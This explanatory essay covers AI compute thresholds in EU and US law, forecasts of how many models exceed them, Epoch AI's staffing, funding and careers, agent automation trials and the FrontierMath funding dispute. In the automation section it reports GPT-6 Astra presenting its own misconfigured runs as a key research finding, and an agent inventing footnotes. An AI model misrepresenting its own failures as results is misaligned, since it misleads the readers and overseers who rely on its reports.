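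Hooker also objects that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Her best example is the executive order's biological threshold. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without seeming much more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could have avoided the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler are also unsure about the biological threshold. For general-purpose models, though, they consider unpredictability a reason to use compute as a filter, because a model trained with more compute than any before it should be tested if its abilities can't be predicted.

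Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts to the distribution of models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures. Heim and Koessler agree that tested capabilities track risk better than compute does. But they argue that a regulator can't get test results before a model is trained, and that a developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making it much less capable.

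### How many models cross the line

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed each fixed compute threshold. They start with the total compute available for AI and assume it grows about 4.1× a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4× and 6.3×. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest run each year takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute. The rest of the distribution follows the pattern of 2017–2023, when models in the top band, within a factor of ten of the largest one, used about 90% of the compute and those in the next band down used about 9%. They then fill each band with models of random size until the compute runs out, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

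| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The figures are cumulative. If the median forecast for 2026 is right, the EU's evaluation unit has about one employee for every two models above the EU's compute threshold. Some of these models fall outside the Act because they are never offered in Europe, and others may not count as general-purpose. But the forecast also leaves out versions modified by other companies and models too obscure for Epoch AI's database of notable models, from which Kumar and Manning took their data.

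The method's 90% intervals contained all the actual counts for 2020–2023, but this is a weak test because many of the model's settings came from the same years. Epoch AI's count of April 2025 found about 30 models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶, which is compatible with the forecast for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By 2030 it projects 235, with 61 and 528 in the same two scenarios. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A new count would also be uncertain, because outsiders seem to have greatly overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models.

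Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold defined relative to the largest training run so far. A law covering every new model within a factor of ten of that run would apply to a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a stable number, but it is stable largely because the method assumes that compute is always distributed in the same way below the largest run. The actual counts from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, which are erratic but show no steady rise.

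### Why a fixed line fails in both directions

Suppose a government sets a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP on the day the largest training run reaches it. The largest runs then grow 5× a year, so they are ten times bigger after about 17 months. Algorithmic efficiency also improves, which reduces the compute needed to match that first model. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the compute needed falls to 10²⁵ FLOP after about 25 months. If it improves 10× a year, which some researchers find plausible once post-training is included, the same fall takes 12 months.

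| Time since the law | Largest run | Compute to match the first model, at 3× a year | The same, at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 5×10²⁶ | 3.3×10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 2.5×10²⁷ | 1.1×10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |

After two years, the law covers every model trained with between 10²⁶ and 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP, including many well behind the frontier, but misses equally capable models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the original compute. To keep covering the same capability, the government would have to lower the threshold by a factor of three every year, or ten at the faster rate of efficiency growth, whereas covering only the largest runs would require raising it fivefold every year. Even at the slower rate, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 15 after one year and 225 after two.

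Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced at any given time, so the EU's threshold should rise with the frontier. A law against a particular danger, such as help with building biological weapons, has to lower its threshold as the dangerous capability takes less compute to reach, unless tests show that models at that level of capability are harmless after all or society has learned to cope with them.

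### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

France and Germany pressed the Commission in 2025 to raise the EU's threshold and ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who does not oppose regulation, also supported revising it. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules and promised to brief member states that September. In November 2025 it proposed the simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, without a new threshold. The industry group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called this a missed chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

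Bertuzzi (2026) noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were likely to cross it within months. The Act's own wording supports those who want a higher threshold, since training compute of 10²⁵ FLOP no longer by itself places a model among the most advanced. The arguments for keeping the current threshold are predictability and the growing number of capable models that need little compute. Developers of harmless models can already contest the presumption, but they must first assemble the evidence.

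The United States is debating whether to adopt the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed that federal rules should apply to large developers of models above that threshold, and in October a bill it had drafted with the same threshold leaked from Congress. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks argued that small firms would find compliance costs harder to bear than large laboratories, which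 could strengthen the established companies.

The trend data supports the word "eventually". If the computing power that a dollar buys grows 49% a year, a training run that cost $7 million in 2024 costs about $3 million two years later, which many start-ups can afford. But the data also supports the lower threshold. Going by Anthropic's disclosure, most of its 2026 models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, including some that advanced the frontier.

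A test of developer size would address much of Sacks's objection, since he has said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they were limited to true frontier companies. Revenue is easy to check and does not depend on how anyone counts FLOP. But a revenue test can miss a small company that trains a dangerous model, and training one becomes cheaper every year. California combines revenue and compute tests, so a small developer above 10²⁶ FLOP still has to report on its models but avoids the heaviest duties.

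Anthropic's draft also included a harm test, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This broadly follows Heim and Koessler's scheme, in which compute determines whom the government watches and a closer measure of danger determines what it may do. Safety advocates objected that such a high bar would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

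Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Liability needs no threshold, and it puts the cost on whoever causes the harm. Heim and Koessler agree that it should apply regardless of a model's compute. But courts award damages after the harm, which is of limited use against the catastrophes Amodei has in mind, because there might be too many victims, or the developer might be too poor, for the damages to be paid.

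## How people enter this work

Few people produce the figures that lawmakers and lobbyists argue over. Epoch AI (2026) reported 21 full-time staff in 2025. The evidence on how people enter the field is mostly anecdotal, and it covers the careers of those who got in but leaves out people who tried and failed.

### From a paper to an institute

Six people from six institutions, several of them still students, wrote the 2022 paper on training compute. They founded Epoch, later renamed Epoch AI, with Eduardo Infante-Roldán, who is now a software engineer on its staff. *Announcing Epoch* lists the founders' fields as machine learning, statistics, economics, forecasting, physics, and computer and software engineering.

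| Author | Institution in 2022 | Later career |
|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | University of Aberdeen | Executive director of Epoch AI |
| Tamay Besiroglu | MIT | Deputy director of Epoch AI; co-founder of the start-up Mechanize in 2025 |
| Lennart Heim | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Research on compute policy at GovAI, then at the think tank RAND |
| Marius Hobbhahn | University of Tübingen | Co-founder and head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour |
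| Anson Ho | University of St Andrews | Researcher at Epoch AI |
| Pablo Villalobos | Complutense University of Madrid | Lead author of Epoch AI's forecasts of data supply |

The six did this work before they founded an organisation that employs people to do it, and few newcomers can follow that route. Their later careers show where the skill is useful. Heim co-wrote the main defence of compute thresholds, and Hobbhahn moved from measuring what goes into models to testing how they behave.

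Epoch AI gives its founding year as 2021 on one of its pages and as 2022, the year of its first large grant, on its *For press* page. It had no legal status of its own at first, so the charity Rethink Priorities acted as its fiscal sponsor and received donations for it. Epoch AI became an independent nonprofit in early 2025. In January 2026 its board consisted of Sevilla, its head of operations María de la Lama, and two outside researchers, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra.

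Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The grants listed on Epoch AI's *Support us* page add up to about $47.8 million since June 2022. Nearly half of that came from a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, which is more than four times what Epoch AI spent in 2025.

### What the researchers do

Epoch AI published 14 reports and papers in 2025, 30% fewer than the year before. But it published more "Data Insights" (short analyses built around one chart), reaching 38, and ten times as many newsletter issues, reaching 40. A new researcher can therefore expect to spend much of their time answering narrow questions quickly, in a form that a journalist or an official can cite.

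The work starts with finding data. Staff track data centre construction through satellite images and permits, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 26 June describes a study of 1,604 job postings by Chinese AI labs. Where companies keep a figure secret, researchers estimate it from public information. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Venkat Somala and Josh You estimate that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65% more than in the second quarter. The total computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of roughly 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, the field's usual unit of comparison, so the average chip was about 20% more powerful.

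Newcomers then need statistics. Isabel Juniewicz and You found that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that there are signs of a further slowdown in the data, but that it is not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations. Much of the skill is in making such judgements, because a less careful analyst could have announced that the boom was ending.

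Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry spent part of the autumn rebuilding the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Their new Bayesian method gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, for example 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. The rebuild changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

Researchers also explain results in person. In 2025 they briefed members of the US Congress, congressional staff and the British government's AI directorate.

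### Getting noticed with public data

Epoch AI's data is free to download and reuse, so an outsider can check a published trend without an employer or a large budget. Parker Whitfill and Aaron Scher challenged Epoch's estimates of algorithmic efficiency, and Ho discussed their arguments at length in his 2026 review. The LessWrong user gw offered a serious alternative to METR's reading of OpenAI's loss curve in a forum post.

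Public data can also lead to policy work. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, used Epoch AI's database of computing clusters to compare Germany's capacity with the rest of the world's. He told Epoch AI that the resulting report informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

These cases show that good reanalysis gets attention, but not that it gets people hired, because Scher already worked in AI governance and Fox already had a policy job. For someone without such a position, publishing a careful correction still takes few resources and demonstrates most of the skills the work requires.

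### What employers ask for

The 8 July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* advertised seven openings. Two were for researchers, one to review other people's benchmarks and one to evaluate frontier models on tasks that are hard to grade. The others were for a benchmarking engineer, a product designer, a finance specialist, a talent scout and a contract data scientist for literature reviews and data analysis. None was specifically for estimating training compute. Someone drawn to the field by Epoch's data on compute may find more openings in measuring what models can do.

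The notice describes duties but doesn't mention degrees or pay. Epoch AI spent about $240,000 per full-time employee in 2025, but that includes contractors, computing and other costs, so it is only a loose upper bound on average pay. The positions advertised that summer were fully remote.

Other employers want a different mix of skills. METR runs experiments on AI agents, so it needs people who can build software and test models with it. GovAI mainly produces policy research, so it needs people who can turn a technical finding into a proposal that a government could adopt. MIT FutureTech, the group behind Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on algorithmic efficiency, recruits largely through academic posts. Its head, Neil Thompson, was one of Epoch's first advisers.

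Government bodies such as the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute also employ technical staff, but nationality and location matter far more there. EU institutions generally hire citizens of member states, and British security work requires vetting.

Several fellowships let newcomers and organisations test whether they suit each other. GovAI has long offered three-month fellowships to people starting out in AI governance. The MATS programme pairs trainees with established researchers, and the Horizon Fellowship has placed technical specialists in the US government and in think tanks. Many former fellows work in the field, but that is weak evidence that the fellowships helped them get there, because the programmes select people who were already likely to succeed.

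### How much of the job AI can do

Anyone training for this work in 2026 has to consider how much of it AI may take over. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Ho tried in February to hand three of his own tasks to AI agents. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and the agents failed all three by his standard, which was whether he would use the result.

| Task | Result | When Ho expected even odds of success |
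|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website of an economic model with over forty parameters | Claude Code made a working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Claude Opus 4.5 made so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's website | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

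The article still had inaccuracies and stilted writing after about forty comments from Ho. Claude and ChatGPT also struggled to publish it, which Ho regards as two hours of grunt work. Claude could not copy the whole document, so it read it one screenshot at a time. At one point ChatGPT's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

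Ho gave AI a 5–10% chance of succeeding at each of the three tasks by the end of 2026. He did not expect to lose his job even once AI could do all three, because he would move on to work it still did badly. For instance, if Claude wrote better podcast questions than the staff, someone would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording. The trial was small and subjective, and Ho made little effort to improve the agents' performance.

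A larger test followed in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

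*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that the score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier criteria. If an employee had handed in any of the results, they would have had to revise or redo it.

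Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, though open-weight models struggled even there. The worst failures involved judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. This is more serious than clumsy writing because a reader who saw only the write-up might believe the finding. In the design test, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of the house style, while a human designer made a simple one.

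On 17 November Epoch AI published a new round with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 was not an acceptable colleague even though it had just made a large gain on benchmarks, raising the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 169 to 174.

The tests understate how much of the institute's work AI already does. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task that AI masters, only the tasks it still fails will remain. The results are also worrying for beginners. Data analysis, which was part of the contract job Epoch AI advertised in July, is among the things models do best. People usually learn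 to design experiments, and to notice when they have gone wrong, by doing this simpler work first.

### Independence and the FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI calls itself a "nonadvocacy" organisation, but it also sells advice. *Work with our experts* offers clients on retainer an answer within 24 hours and lists the EU AI Office, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital and an arm of the hedge fund Bridgewater among Epoch AI's current and former clients. Google DeepMind and xAI have paid it to evaluate their models' mathematical abilities. Its customers therefore include companies whose compute it estimates and a regulator that must decide which of their models exceed a threshold.

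For funding, though, Epoch AI depends much more on its main donor, Coefficient Giving, whose 2025 grants amounted to about 83% of the $10.3 million Epoch AI raised that year. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient Giving's AI governance grants, says the funder often uses figures from Epoch AI's reports in its analysis of when advanced AI will arrive. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI says that all camps in Washington trust Epoch AI. Epoch AI chose that testimonial for its own annual report, so it is weaker evidence than a critic's praise would be.

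The sharpest dispute concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Critics asked whether a company could fairly boast of its score on a test it had paid for and seen.

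Besiroglu replied that the benchmark was sound but that Epoch AI should have disclosed the funding earlier, according to Eulerpool's *Transparency in AI Research*. AIChief's *AI benchmarking group faces criticism over OpenAI funding transparency* reports that he said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems, and that a separate set withheld from OpenAI would allow independent checks. The lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, trusted OpenAI to keep to the agreement but acknowledged that Epoch AI had not yet verified OpenAI's score. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10% of the problems. This does not prove that OpenAI cheated, since the released model differed from the one it had announced and may have used less computation per problem.

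OpenAI later commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, and Epoch AI withheld 20 of them. Epoch AI now also publishes its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. Withholding problems guards against models memorising the answers, and disclosure lets readers judge the remaining risks of bias, but Epoch AI still has an incentive to please a client who may order more work.

### Does the work speed up AI?

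Some critics object to the research itself because estimates that show steady returns to larger training runs could persuade investors to fund more of them. This is plausible, since more than half of the growth in training compute seems to come from higher spending on chips. Epoch AI's report on AI in 2030, which Google DeepMind commissioned, concluded that the obstacles to further scaling could probably be overcome. But nobody has measured how much such reports affect investment, and the leading companies already know their own figures. The public estimates are most useful to people outside those companies, including regulators as well as investors.

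The criticism grew in April 2025, when Besiroglu and his colleagues Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents, and its declared aim is to automate all work. Critics complained that donors worried about the dangers of AI had paid for expertise that the founders were now using to speed up its development.

Sevilla responded for the institute in June 2025 in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?*, which includes a section headed "We are not a company incubator". He argues for publishing on the grounds that people who know more about AI will, on average, make better decisions about it. A reader of the LessWrong version replied that three unusually well-informed employees had just made "an incredibly bad decision". Three people cannot refute a claim about averages, but better information also helps people whose aims the critics oppose.

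Mechanize's founders defend their decision by arguing that full automation will come eventually whoever builds it, and that it should come soon because it will make people far richer. The first argument addresses people who hope to prevent automation altogether. It does not address those who want more time to make AI safe, because the founders themselves believe they can make automation happen sooner.
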